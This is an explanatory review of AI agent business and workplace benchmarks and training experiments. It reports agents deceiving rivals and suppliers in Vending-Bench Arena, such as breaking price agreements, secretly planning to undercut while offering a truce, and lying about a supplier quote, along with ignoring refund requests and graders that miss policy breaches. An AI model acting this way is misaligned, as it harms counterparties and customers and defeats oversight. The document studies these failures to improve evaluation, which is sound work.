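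This comparison favours the program in two ways. Chen and colleagues tried 24 versions and reported the best, and they tested every version with the same random seed as the agents, so the best version may partly fit chance events in one simulated market. They also let the program use the simulator's own table of which advertising channel works best for each group, which agents have to infer from sales records. The result does show that the simulated market rewarded a narrow, steady plan, and that agents often did worse for using the many extra options they had. Given the program's advantages, it doesn't prove that a simple program would beat an agent in a market new to both.

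Chen and colleagues also estimate that a company could finish with about $2.2 billion, roughly 140 times what the program made. They describe this as an approximate calculation, not a strategy anyone could carry out. They assume that the company wins and keeps customers in all 26 groups, then cut the total by about half to allow for friction, so the figure is of little use as a target.

In a shorter, 50-day version, none of the models tested finished with more cash than it started with. Chen and colleagues interpret this as a sign that agents are weak even at short-term goals. The result could equally reflect the delay between spending and income, since Fable 5's best run still showed a large loss on day 30.

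In CEO-Bench, Sol did worse in Codex, and Fable 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code, than in a minimal scaffold with a terminal and a notes file. Both models also took fewer actions per simulated day in Codex and Claude Code. Chen and colleagues suspect that the instructions built into these products suit programming better than running a company. In CORE-Bench, by contrast, Claude Opus 4.5 did far better in Claude Code than in the benchmark's own scaffold.

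### Suppliers that follow rules and suppliers that read e-mail

In Vending-Bench, a language model writes the suppliers' replies, using information about the real companies from the web. The agent can therefore ask for anything and get a plausible answer, but it can also make money by persuading the model that plays the supplier. Chen and colleagues object that such a supplier can reward promises that no real one would accept. For example, an agent might offer to buy 10,000 cans next year in return for half price today. A real wholesaler would want a contract or a deposit, but the model might agree without either, and the simulation might not enforce the promise.

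CEO-Bench uses fixed rules for almost everything. When a large client rejects an offer, it replies with a price that depends on the product's quality and the number of rounds so far. Suppose the client would pay at most $100, opens at 60% of that and closes half the remaining gap each round. Its counter-offers are $60, $80 and $90, whatever arguments the agent makes. The agent's main decision is how long to hold out, because the client stops replying after a set number of rounds.

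Fixed rules make runs easier to repeat and compare, but they limit the agent to actions the designer foresaw. NovaMind's product is only a quality score, because Chen and colleagues found no reliable way to judge an agent's ideas for changing the product. They also left out legal compliance, security and raising money from investors.

Fixed rules also hide some misconduct. If prices are fixed and no supplier reads the agent's messages, the agent gains nothing by inventing a rival's quote, so the simulation cannot show whether it would lie. A simulation in which a language model plays the suppliers and reads the agent's e-mail can test this. Training in such a simulation is risky, though, because an agent rewarded for its final balance could learn whatever wording gets discounts from that particular model.

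### Trading between countries

In *Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026), the agent starts with $80,000 and runs a shop that buys from suppliers and sells to businesses in other countries. The products, supplier prices, minimum orders and delivery times are real data from Alibaba.com, whose parent company employed most of the researchers. The agent needs permission to sell in each market and pays a fine if it trades without it. At the end, unsold stock counts towards net worth at a reduced value, which is less generous than the treatment of stock in the first Vending-Bench.

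Pan and colleagues ran 15 models ten times each and ranked them by average result, which is more reliable than taking the best of three runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest average, $188,488, and MiniMax M2.5 had the lowest, $20,856. Just over half of all runs lost money, and only four models kept at least their starting capital in every run.

A strategy designed by experts finished with $436,195, more than twice the best average for a model. It estimates demand, updates the estimates as sales come in, and uses them to set prices, buy stock and choose where to advertise. Unlike the program in CEO-Bench, it uses only information that agents can also see, so its result is a fairer measure of what the agents missed. All the ranked runs used the same market conditions, so the order might change in another market.

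The agents made money in different ways. Gemini 3.1 Pro charged high prices and averaged a 52% margin on its orders but sold only 66% of its stock, while GPT-5.6 Sol sold 94% at a 39% margin. Weaker models often got the arithmetic wrong. In one run, MiniMax M2.5 priced each product the same in every country, even though it had information showing that shipping costs and tariffs differed, and 98 of its 142 orders lost money.

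Pan and colleagues also checked whether the simulation rewards good business decisions. They took a working strategy and changed one part at a time, either neglecting it or replacing it with an obvious shortcut, such as buying only the cheapest products. The original strategy earned more in all five areas they tested.

YC-Bench, which Muyu He and colleagues released in 2026, also tests long-term planning and consistent execution in a business. Pan and colleagues say that both it and Vending-Bench cover a narrower range of commercial work than their own test does.

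### Agents in competition

In Vending-Bench Arena, the competitive version of Vending-Bench 2, several agents run vending machines in the same place and can e-mail, trade with and pay one another. Each agent's goal is to make more money than the others. The agents know that their rivals are AI systems but not which models they are. They can report misconduct to the site's management, but every report gets the same automatic reply and management never acts.

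A round in July 2026 included GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3. Sol and the others bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell them for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch account quoted in Reece (2026).

Each agent has a strong incentive to cheat on such an agreement. Suppose 90 customers a day buy from the cheapest machine and divide equally when prices match. At $2.15, each of the three agents sells 30 bottles a day for a profit of $19.50. An agent that drops its price to $2.14 sells all 90 bottles for a profit of $57.60 a day until the others respond.

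Opus 5 soon behaved worse than Sol. It rejected one price floor because it might break the Sherman Act, the American law against price-fixing, but then proposed that the agents divide the products among themselves, which may break the same law. It offered a truce in the price war while planning, in its internal reasoning, to keep undercutting on the most profitable products. It also dropped an agreement with Kimi K3 and did not tell Kimi K3 for a week. Andon Labs counted 11 broken agreements by Opus 5 across its runs, two by Sol and one by Kimi K3.

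TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) attributes Opus 5's record of $11,182 to these competitive runs, but according to TechFeed, that figure is its average when trading alone. In the July round, Sol came first with about $7,400, Opus 5 second with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 third with about $3,200, so the agent that broke the most agreements did not win.

Earlier models show no simple relationship between conduct and profit either. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model behaved better than its predecessors and earned less, although it still joined some price cartels. The company's *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, published less than two weeks later, describes a return to deceptive negotiation. Fable 5 lied to a supplier about a cheaper quote and planned to make a rival depend on it for stock so that it could dictate the rival's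 prices. It still earned less than Opus 4.7 and lost the competitive test.

Days before the Opus 5 results came out, Anthropic reported that the model had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models, but Anthropic's standard audits do not combine a profit motive, rivals and weak oversight as the Arena does. One objection to the Arena is that agents may treat the simulation as a game in which bluffing is acceptable. Petersson replies that people can tell a video game from real life, but nobody has established that AI models reliably separate a test from live work. The distinction may matter less for training, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earned the score, whether or not the model took the situation seriously.

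### What profit leaves out

Some of the things a profit score doesn't measure cost very little to do properly. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 paid $8.54 in refunds across six competitive runs, while Sol paid $655 and still won. If Sol's total also covers six runs, it averaged about $109 per run, a small fraction of a final balance of $7,400. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund requests would save money and tokens, since there was no clear penalty. This was correct judged only by the score, but the saving was so small that the balance barely distinguishes an agent that treats its customers fairly from one that does not.

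Business Arena gives a similar result for customer service. Pan and colleagues found that answering buyers' questions with evidence about the product earned only $5,600 more than sending generic replies, while choosing products well was worth $63,600. Claude Opus 4.8 turned 84% of enquiries into sales, the highest rate of any model, but its overall business was weak. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which ended with the most money, converted 57% and left many more questions unanswered. Training an agent on profit would therefore reward better product choices much more than better treatment of customers.

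The final balance also doesn't reflect what would happen to the company afterwards. In its best CEO-Bench run, GPT-5.6 Sol gradually reduced its customer base to zero by day 420 and took second place. Opus 4.8 had lost all its customers by the middle of its best run and came third. Running down a company to collect cash makes sense if the simulation ends on day 500, but an owner who wanted the business to continue would much prefer Fable 5's company, which still had customers in the final week. A grader could count the expected value of future subscriptions, but the score would then depend partly on a forecast.

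Another remedy is to fine agents for misconduct, as Business Arena does. MiniMax M2.5 averaged $51,750 in fines, nearly two-thirds of its starting capital, so ignoring the rules lowered its score. Fable 5 paid no fines, even though it had colluded on prices in Andon Labs' simulation, which had no enforcement. But Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged about $2,900 in fines and still came first. An agent that sees only its final balance can treat a fine of that size as another business expense. Designers can also fine only the kinds of misconduct they anticipated.

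## Tests in sandboxed workplaces with an inspectable final state

Most office assignments result in changed records rather than a profit or loss. An employee who handles a refund, for example, updates the order and perhaps sends an e-mail and adds a calendar entry. In a sandboxed workplace, a program checks such records after the agent finishes.

### How designers copy a workplace

Live services make poor test sites because they change on their own, and a tester cannot reset them or read their databases. The simplest substitute is a small database with a set of functions for reading and changing it. AppWorld, the set of simulated everyday applications used in the Explorer-Zero experiment, works this way. Its nine services include simplified versions of Gmail, Amazon and the payment app Venmo, according to *ProST* (2025), a paper on training small models. The agent operates them by writing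 code.

In *TheAgentCompany*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2024) set up an imaginary software firm on their own servers, using real open-source programs for code, documents, project plans and chat. They filled the programs with data and can reset them before each attempt.

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates a whole desktop computer. A script restores a saved virtual machine (a simulated computer that runs inside a real one), downloads the task's files and opens the right windows. When the agent stops, one function retrieves the data needed to judge the result and another checks it. For example, if the task was to delete Amazon's cookies from the browser, the first function retrieves the cookie data and the second checks whether any Amazon cookies remain. The 369 tasks needed 134 different test functions.

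These tests take a lot of labour to build. OSWorld took about 1,800 hours, or five per task, and TheAgentCompany took about 3,000 hours, or 17 per task.

### One refund request

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on customer service for a shop and an airline. The agent has a written policy and can call functions that read or change the company's database. It talks to a customer played by a second language model, which follows an instruction the agent can't see.

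In one task, the customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order. Davis wants to know how much money each option would save and prefers the larger saving. The return is worth $54.04 and the exchange $41.64, so the agent should return the bottle. In simplified form, the records should change as follows:

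| Record | Before | Required afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the order | delivered | return requested |
| Items to return | none | water bottle |
| Destination of the refund | none | Davis's credit card |
| Davis's address and other orders | as recorded | unchanged |
| All other customers' records | as recorded | unchanged |

The grader compares the agent's final database with the one that the single correct change would produce. It also searches the agent's messages for the two amounts. The score is:

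score = D × M

D is 1 if the two databases are identical and 0 otherwise. M is 1 if the messages contain both amounts and 0 otherwise.

The hidden instruction describes Davis as in debt. Suppose an agent handles the return correctly and then cancels one of Davis's other orders to save Davis more money. Davis gets the refund, but the databases no longer match, so the agent scores zero.

| What the agent did | D | M | Score |
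|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded the return and gave both amounts | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Recorded the return but gave one amount | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Recorded the return, gave both amounts and cancelled another order | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Recorded the return and gave both amounts, but never asked Davis to confirm | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The agent in the last row broke the shop's policy but still received a full score of 1. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that such a score may be necessary but not sufficient for success.

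Comparing whole databases is fair only if the task has exactly one right outcome. If Davis had not stated a preference between the return and the exchange, two agents could both act correctly and leave different databases. Yao and colleagues therefore rewrote each instruction until they found no ambiguity, and ran every shop task more than 40 times to find suspicious ones, but some faults remained. According to *MAD-OPD* (2026), the benchmark's maintainers have since fixed more than 75 tasks in its successor, but *J-tau* (2026) still reports invalid tasks.

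### Checks for unwanted changes

Comparing whole databases catches every unwanted change to the records, but it also fails an agent for harmless differences, such as the wording of a reminder. AppWorld instead uses a list of assertions, statements about the final database that must all be true. For the refund, two assertions could be that the order's status is "return requested" and that the money goes to Davis's card. Neither would detect the cancelled order, so the tests must also check that nothing changed except what the task required. AppWorld includes checks for such side effects.

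Checks for forbidden changes complicate partial credit, because an agent that does nothing passes all of them. If a task had two required changes and eight forbidden ones, an idle agent would score 80%. *AutomationBench*, from the workflow company Zapier, covers business tasks that may involve customer records, an inbox, a calendar and a chat service at once. *Occamy-1.0* (2026) explains that its scoring removes the credit an agent could get by doing nothing.

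When Shepard and Salimans (2026) released *AutomationBench* in April, the best models scored below 10%. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page now lists 53.9% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 51.4% for Fable 5.2.

The records used to judge success don't show every harm an agent causes, so *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), the successor to OSWorld, adds separate side-effect checks to some tasks. In one case, an agent uploaded a software project as asked but exposed a secret access key stored in one of the project's files. In another, an agent saw that the computer had about 398 megabytes free and still downloaded 372 megabytes of audio, which filled the disk. These checks don't affect the completion score, so training on that score alone would not discourage either action.

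### Reliability in customer service

GPT-4o scored highest in the original τ-bench results, completing 61.2% of the shop tasks and 35.2% of the airline tasks. When Yao and colleagues removed the policy from its instructions, its shop score fell by only 4.4 points, so it could complete most of those tasks using common sense. Its airline score fell by 22.4 points, because rules about baggage and fare classes are harder to guess.

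A company also needs an agent to succeed every time. Yao and colleagues introduced a measure of this called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. If it succeeded in c of n trials, the estimate for that task is:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials from c. An agent that succeeded in six of eight trials of a task has a success rate of 75%, but its pass^4 is 15/70, or about 21%. The benchmark's pass^k is the average over all tasks.

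GPT-4o's pass^8 on the shop tasks was below 25%. If every task had the same 61.2% chance of success, pass^8 would be about 2%, so the model must have been fairly reliable on some tasks and poor on others.

Later versions are harder. In the telephone-support tasks of *τ²-Bench* (2025), the customer also has tools, and the agent has to talk the customer through using them. *τ-Knowledge* (2026) adds a bank with 698 internal documents. The agent has to find the relevant policy in these documents, and it learns of some tools only by reading them. *Learning on the Job* (2026) puts the best published success rates on the bank tasks at around 25%, rising to only about 40% even when the agent gets the necessary documents at the start.

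### A simulated firm with checkpoints

TheAgentCompany's 175 tasks cover programming, project management, finance, personnel and administration. Some require the agent to get information from colleagues, who are played by a language model and reply through the firm's chat service.

Each task has several checkpoints worth different numbers of points. In one programming task, the checkpoints are that the agent has copied a project's code, built the program and started it as a server. Most graders are short programs that examine files and services, but some also examine the agent's actions, such as the pages it visited. Partial credit follows this formula:

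score = 0.5 × (points earned / points available) + 0.5 × F

F is 1 if the agent passes every checkpoint and 0 otherwise. An agent that earns four of five points scores 0.4, and the fifth point raises its score to 1. This large final step is meant to reward finishing the job.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, had the best result Xu and colleagues report. It completed 30.3% of the tasks and scored 39.3% with partial credit. Under the scoring formula, this means it earned about a quarter of the available points on the tasks it did not finish, so it was not close to finishing most of them. These results are too old to show what current agents can do.

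The models did better at programming than at administrative and financial tasks that most people would find easier. Xu and colleagues suspect that developers had concentrated on coding, which has plentiful public training data, while office records are usually private. Poor communication also caused failures. In one task, a colleague told the agent to introduce itself to Chen Xinyi next, and the agent treated the task as finished without doing so. In another, the agent could not find the person it needed to ask, so it gave a different user that person's name. A checkpoint that looked only for a message to someone with the right name would have accepted the result.

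### A whole computer

In 2024, the best agent completed 12.24% of OSWorld's tasks, while computer science students who had not used the software before completed 72.36%. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) listed a best score of 90.2% in August. XLANG Lab's *OSWorld* page records a major revision in July 2025, so the two agent scores are not strictly comparable. The 90.2% score may be near the maximum if Epoch AI's estimate that about 10% of tasks contain serious errors still holds.

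*OSWORLD 2.0* is a much harder test. Its 108 tasks average 27 checkpoints each. In one, the agent files an expense claim by following a written guide and matching receipts to bank charges and e-mails. While it works, a new e-mail arrives that changes what it should claim.

At launch in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of the tasks and earned 54.8% in partial credit. Claude Opus 5 now leads the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page, with 44.3% of tasks completed and 77.7% in partial credit. That means it earned about 60% of the credit on the tasks it did not finish, so its unfinished claims and reports may be mostly right but still unusable.

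Developers often publish only the higher, partial-credit figure. Anthropic reports 89.3% for Fable 5.2 on part of a later version, OSWorld 2.1, and labels the score as partial credit. OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra on OSWorld 2.0, at about 40 minutes per task in a simulation. This is probably also partial credit, because the leaderboard lists the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at 62.7% for partial credit and 27.3% for tasks completed.

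### What the final state leaves out

The final database doesn't record how the agent treated people. In the refund task, a rude message that contains "54.04" and "41.64" scores the same as a polite one with the same numbers. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) also notes that this kind of grading ignores efficiency, so an agent that asks the customer the same question five times loses no points.

Sensible refusals are hard to recognise from the final state because they often leave it unchanged. Suppose a customer demands a refund that the policy forbids, so the database should stay unchanged. An agent that explains the rule and suggests an alternative leaves the same records as one that refuses without a reason or stops responding. OSWorld partly solves this by including 30 impossible tasks, which the agent passes only by declaring them impossible. This distinguishes a refusal from inactivity, but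 an agent could still declare a task impossible because it gave up, without knowing why the task was impossible.

A program can confirm that a memo exists, has the right title and contains certain figures, but not that it is clear or persuasive. Both TheAgentCompany and *OSWORLD 2.0* use a language model for some judgments of this kind. In *OSWORLD 2.0*, the model answers yes-or-no questions, such as whether an e-mail suits its context, and its answers determine 11.5% of the total score.

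The need for automatic checks also affects which tasks designers choose. Xu and colleagues say their tasks are fairly straightforward for this reason, and that they left out creative work such as thinking of new products or designing a system. *τ^τ-Bench* (2026), in which an agent builds a customer-service agent for a client, has a similar limit. Every fact the agent needs is in a document or known to the client, and the documents do not contradict one another. In real projects, requirements may be missing or inconsistent, and noticing this is part of the job.

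### How well models stand in for customers

Using a model to play the customer makes it affordable to run thousands of conversations, but the agent's score then depends partly on how that model behaves. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 such models with 451 people on the same 165 τ-bench tasks, using the same agent. The models were more cooperative than the people and behaved more alike. They gave more information at the start and objected less often when a conversation went wrong. When models judged the service, they also often rated it more favourably than people did.

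Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for τ-bench's shop tasks. Tests with simulated customers overestimated the agent's success on moderately difficult tasks but underestimated it on hard ones, although cooperative customers might be expected to make every agent look better. A fixed correction to the total score would therefore not remove these errors. The simulated customers were also a poorer substitute for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English than for other groups.

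Seshadri and colleagues also found that changing the model that played the customer could change the agent's success rate by up to nine percentage points, which makes results hard to compare across papers that use different customer models. For example, *Learning on the Job* uses GPT-5.2 as the customer and *MAD-OPD* uses Claude Opus 4.6, so a gap of a few points between their agents may come from the customer models.

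Designers can make simulated customers more dependable by limiting their actions. In *τ²-Bench*, the customer can inspect and change only what its tools allow. Its error rate was 16%, compared with 40% for the customer in the original shop tasks, and its critical error rate was 6%, compared with 12%. Fewer errors show only that the model follows its role more closely. It may still behave unlike a real customer, who may be confused, impatient or wrong about the problem.

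The difference matters more in training than in testing. If a simulated customer rarely objects, an agent has little chance to learn to handle objections. The same concern applies to workplaces that a model generates in bulk for training, as in *AgentMercury* (2026).

### How long the tasks are

Designers often describe these tasks as long, but most are short by the standards of a working day.

| Benchmark | Typical length for an agent | Median time for a person |
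|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | 9.8 calls to applications on average | not reported |
| τ-bench | at most 30 actions | not reported |
| TheAgentCompany | about 27 steps for the best agent | not measured |
| OSWorld | a minimum of 6 steps for the median task | just under 2 minutes |
| *OSWORLD 2.0* | 318 tool calls on average for Claude Opus 4.7 | about 1.6 hours |

Step counts are not equivalent, because one step may be a mouse click or a program that makes many changes. The time a person needs is more informative. An *OSWORLD 2.0* task takes a person about 48 times as long as an original OSWorld task, but a person could still finish 25 *OSWORLD 2.0* tasks in a 40-hour week.

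In the June results, agents did worse on longer tasks. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, but none of the models shown completed any that take more than 163 minutes. Agents often lost track of earlier instructions or missed messages that arrived while they were working. They spent less than 7% of their effort finding and repairing their own mistakes.

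The time a task takes a person only partly explains how hard it is for agents. Among tasks that take a person less than half an hour, 44% were hard for the agents and only 11% were easy. One reason is that agents see the screen only in occasional screenshots. In a travel-booking task, an advertisement moves around the screen, and its close button has moved by the time the agent clicks.

Work that lasts for weeks also makes demands that these tests rarely include. New information changes the job partway through in only 10 of the 108 *OSWORLD 2.0* tasks, and the agent needs to ask the user something in only six. No task lasts long enough for an employee to forget why the team made a decision two weeks earlier, or for a customer to change priorities after seeing a first version. A high score would show that an agent can finish an afternoon's assignment, but it would be weak evidence that the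 agent could manage a month-long project made up of them.

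## Training experiments: whether gains carry beyond the constructed environment

To find out whether constructed environments are useful for training, researchers train a model in them and then give the original and trained versions the same test. The gain has transferred if it appears on tasks unlike those used in training. Eight studies from 2026 made this comparison, nearly all with freely available models from Alibaba's Qwen family, and in all eight the trained model did better on average than the original. But some of the test tasks closely resemble the training tasks, and some of the largest gains may have little to do with the environments.

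The studies use reinforcement learning, imitation or both. In imitation, also called supervised fine-tuning, a stronger model (the teacher) attempts the tasks and the student model learns to reproduce the teacher's actions. Imitation results are harder to interpret because the student may improve by picking up abilities the teacher already had.

### Practice at rebuilding programs

Two teams trained models on the task used in ProgramBench. *MindForge* (Chen, Chang and colleagues, 2026) started with 2,235 projects from curated lists of command-line programs. One agent rejected programs that needed the internet or special hardware, and another wrote a script to compile each of the rest. An automatic check then compiled each program again from scratch and confirmed that both copies gave identical output. This left 1,002 programs. The teacher model, GLM-5.2, supplied attempts at rebuilding 562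 of them.

For MindForge, Chen and colleagues kept any attempt that the teacher submitted and that compiled, whether or not the program behaved correctly. They then trained Qwen3.6-27B on 973 such attempts. The trained model passed 49.51% of ProgramBench's tests, up from 37.98% before training, which closed about 43% of the gap to the teacher's 64.60%. It improved on 152 of the 200 programs and got worse on 43.

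The model also improved on seven other software benchmarks. Its score for translating C projects into Rust rose from 47% to 78%. On SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of fixing reported bugs, it rose from 68.80% to 73.84%. Its score for building a whole project from a written description rose 10.70 points when it could see tests, but only 4.56 when it could not. Practice at rebuilding software therefore helped with other programming, but these benchmarks don't measure whether it helps with other kinds of work.

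*ProgramGym* keeps 1,648 of 30,459 candidate projects, or about 5%. An agent downloads what each program needs and writes a script that must compile it offline. If the script fails, the agent gets the error messages and tries again. Other agents write tests for different parts of the program. Four automatic checks remove the same kinds of bad tests as in ProgramBench: tests that the original program fails, that give inconsistent results, that a dummy program passes, or that check too little.

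The process produced 665,512 tests, an average of 404 per program, and used about 83 million tokens per environment. The developers then selected the teacher's attempts by the share of tests they passed. Training on these attempts raised Qwen3.8-27B's average on ProgramBench from 34.87% to 42.84%. This gain is smaller than MindForge's, although the training examples were better checked. The studies used different base models, teachers and scaffolds, so the smaller gain is not evidence against selecting by tests.

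The average rose, but the share of programs that passed at least 95% of their tests fell from 3.5% to 1.5%, or from seven programs to three, and the only fully solved program was no longer solved. The average can rise despite such losses because a copy that improves from 30% to 50% raises it more than a copy that slips from 96% to 94% lowers it. The difference of four programs could also be due to chance.

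The same researchers built Program-Agent, a scaffold that makes the agent follow a routine. In one session, the agent studies the original program and records what it does. In a second, it writes the code from those notes without access to the original, and in a third, it compares the two programs and lists the differences. Coding and review then alternate for up to five rounds. The table shows the share of ProgramBench tests passed with this scaffold and with Claude Code.

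| | Claude Code | Program-Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3.8-27B | 34.87% | 55.71% |
| After training | 42.84% | 56.25% |

The scaffold alone added 20.84 points, more than twice as much as training alone. Training added only 0.54 points when the model already had the better scaffold, so the scaffold's routine seems to provide most of what the model learned. The scaffold helped because it repeated rounds of coding. With a single round, the trained model scored 43.49%, about the same as in Claude Code.

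### Practice at reproducing figures

Falck and colleagues made paper reproduction practical for reinforcement learning by reducing each task to a single figure. A language model finds a figure showing results in a paper and removes it. The agent then has an hour and one-seventh of a GPU to run the experiment, on a smaller scale if necessary, and redraw the figure. The researchers made 310 tasks from 100 papers. They used 242 machine learning tasks for training and 68 tasks from papers that apply AI to science for testing.

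A scaled-down experiment rarely matches the original numbers, so these tasks have no checkable end state. One model writes a rubric for each task without seeing the missing graph. Another, GPT-5.5, judges the attempt by examining the agent's code, actions and results for ten minutes, with the original graph for comparison. During training, Falck and colleagues averaged three of these judgments to reduce noise. They also had the judge estimate how much each turn contributed, so that a good decision in a poor attempt could get more credit.

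Their agent, Faraday, is a version of Qwen3.6-27B that directs GPT-5.5 much as a researcher might direct a coding assistant. Before training, the pair scored lower than every other system tested. Afterwards, it beat both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 working alone on 60% of the science tasks, with an average score 6% above Claude's. One of the training papers tested whether an agent could learn skills in the game Minecraft and apply them to new tasks. Faraday ran the learning stage. Claude's best attempt instead used a library of skills written in advance, so it did not test the paper's main claim.

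The same judge scored Faraday in both training and testing, so Faraday may also have learned to produce what that judge rates highly. Falck and colleagues compared the judge's rankings with those of human experts using Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 for opposite orders to +1 for identical ones. Tau was 0.19 between the judge and the experts, and 0.30 among the experts. Without ties, this means the judge put about 60% of pairs in the same order as an expert, while two experts agreed on about 65%. The comparison used tasks on which two versions of the judge disagreed most, so agreement on ordinary tasks is probably higher. In a separate study, experts preferred Faraday to both rivals in 29 of 41 cases, but these were all cases where the judge had already given Faraday a large advantage.

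### Tasks built backwards from an answer

Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026), in *TEV*, create the answer before the task, so they don't need a judge. A program first generates complete, correct data, such as the customers, products and sales of a retailer. It writes the data to ordinary files and then damages them in known ways, for example by duplicating some records and removing others. The agent has to repair the damage and produce a clean database. Because the program has the undamaged data, it can specify the right answer and what the work should look like at every stage. Coding agents helped write these programs, but a finished program can produce new tasks without a language model.

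The known stages also provide partial credit. Each stage has a weight and a score between 0 and 1, and its credit cannot exceed the score of any earlier stage it depends on. The reward is:

progress = sum of (weight × credit) over all stages

reward = F + 0.25 × progress

F is 1 if the agent submits a correct final result and 0 otherwise. Suppose a task has three stages: cleaning the customer list (weight 0.3), loading the sales (0.3) and calculating monthly totals (0.4). An agent cleans the list perfectly but loads only half the sales correctly. Its totals look right but depend on the sales, so they also get only half credit:

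progress = 0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.65

The reward is about 0.16, whereas pass-or-fail grading would give zero.

Hu and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B on 1,170 of these tasks, which they designed to resemble the computing and mathematics part of Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks. On that part, the model solved 16% of tasks on the first attempt, up from 12%, and 28% at least once in five attempts, up from 17%. The published percentages fit a test of 18 tasks, so the second increase is from three tasks to five.

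A test further from the training environment used selected tasks from two versions of Terminal-Bench, which covers difficult command-line work. Each task takes an expert about eight hours. The first-attempt success rate rose from 9% to 14% on 22 tasks from version 3.0 and from 4% to 10% on 18 tasks from version 4.0. On the smaller set, the gain amounts to about one more task solved per pass through the test.

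Partial credit seems to have been essential. In an experiment with a smaller model, training with pass-or-fail rewards left the average score on Agents' Last Exam at 0.25, the same as with no training. Training on the same tasks with rewards for partial progress raised it to 0.29. This is direct evidence that the sparse training signal from long tasks is a practical problem.

Shen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play*, also work backwards, but from a solved mathematical problem. The problem might be how much stock to order in each period, given customer demand, limited storage and a fee for each order. A standard solver finds the best possible result. A language model then turns the problem into a scenario with at least ten tools, using a real document for the setting, and hides the numbers. The agent must use the tools to discover the demand, and it cannot undo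 a bad order. Each environment cost one to three cents, so all 3,300 cost less than $100.

The score compares the agent's result with the best possible one and with a simple default strategy:

score = (agent's result − default result) / (best result − default result)

The score cannot fall below 0 or rise above 1. If the default strategy earns 100 and the best one earns 500, an agent that earns 380 scores 0.70.

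Shen and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on three families of problems. The model's mean score across five families, at least two of them new to it, rose from 0.204 to 0.815. Scores rose by an average of 0.56 on new problems from the three training families and by 0.63 on unseen kinds of optimization problems. The gains were much smaller, 0.24 and 0.16, on two groups of problems with different kinds of decisions or less access to information.

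They then gave the model a simulated online business to run for 365 days. Over five runs, its average final balance was 182,844, compared with 54,294 before training and 165,224 for Qwen3.7-Max, a stronger Alibaba model. The model went bankrupt once before training and never afterward. The trained model's runs lasted between 1,147 and 1,825 turns, while the training tasks had averaged about 60. This is some of the best evidence that practice on fairly short tasks can help with much longer ones. But there were only five runs, and eight of the nine researchers also helped build the shop benchmark. Inventory control is also one of their problem families, so the shop may be more familiar to the model than it appears.

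### Office and business work

Both of these methods suit tasks that a program can generate from scratch. *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-Horizon Work Agents* (2026) describes WorkForge, a system from Tencent and Fudan University that starts with real files instead. Experts describe a workflow, such as a teacher marking a test and preparing explanations of the common mistakes. An agent searches the web for suitable material and assembles a folder of, on average, 42 files. The system extracts facts from the files, then bases the assignment and the grading criteria on those facts. Programs check exact requirements, and a language model judges the rest.

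WorkForge's developers made 16,665 tasks and used imitation to train two models. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base rose from 45.5 to 73.6 on GDPval, the benchmark based on real occupations. However, this model had been trained to predict text but not yet to be a useful assistant, so any reasonable set of worked examples might have raised its score considerably. Qwen3.5-27B, which had already been trained as an assistant, rose only from 79.4 to 82.4. This three-point gain is a better guide to what such environments add to a finished model, although the two models also differ in design.

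In a small experiment with 1,000 attempts in each training set, selecting examples by both program checks and model judgments worked better than using either alone. The trained model scored 22.1 on Agents' Last Exam when its examples were selected for a high average of the two, compared with 14.9 for program checks alone and 15.6 for model judgments alone. At least for office work, the end state that a program can check may be too narrow a measure to identify the best examples.

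*AgentMercury* builds each simulated company from a short business scenario, creating its services, tools and database, along with rules that should hold across them. For example, an event in one service may require a new record in another. The simulation doesn't apply these rules itself, so the agent has to follow them, and the grader checks the database afterwards. Of the 4,783 companies, 4,326 provided a total of 43,300 tasks. The main training run used only 3,200 of these tasks.

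The companies are less varied than you would expect from these numbers. Every task offers the same ten basic tools for employee records, e-mail and chat, plus four standard tools for each additional type of record. About 8% of task descriptions nearly duplicate another, usually because two companies share a template.

After reinforcement learning, Qwen3.5-4B's score rose from 12.3 to 15.7 on EnterpriseOps-Gym, a separate test of business tasks. Its score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 45.9 to 56.0, although the training tasks were not mathematics problems. *AgentMercury* interprets this as evidence of general learning.

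The small model's gain on the mathematics test may have come from finishing more answers within its limit of about 32,000 tokens for the question and answer together, rather than from better mathematics. The reward penalized repetitive and unfinished answers, and unfinished answers became much less common during training. A larger model with four times the limit rose only from 91.0 to 91.9, but it had little room to improve. Testing the small model with a higher limit would help settle the question.

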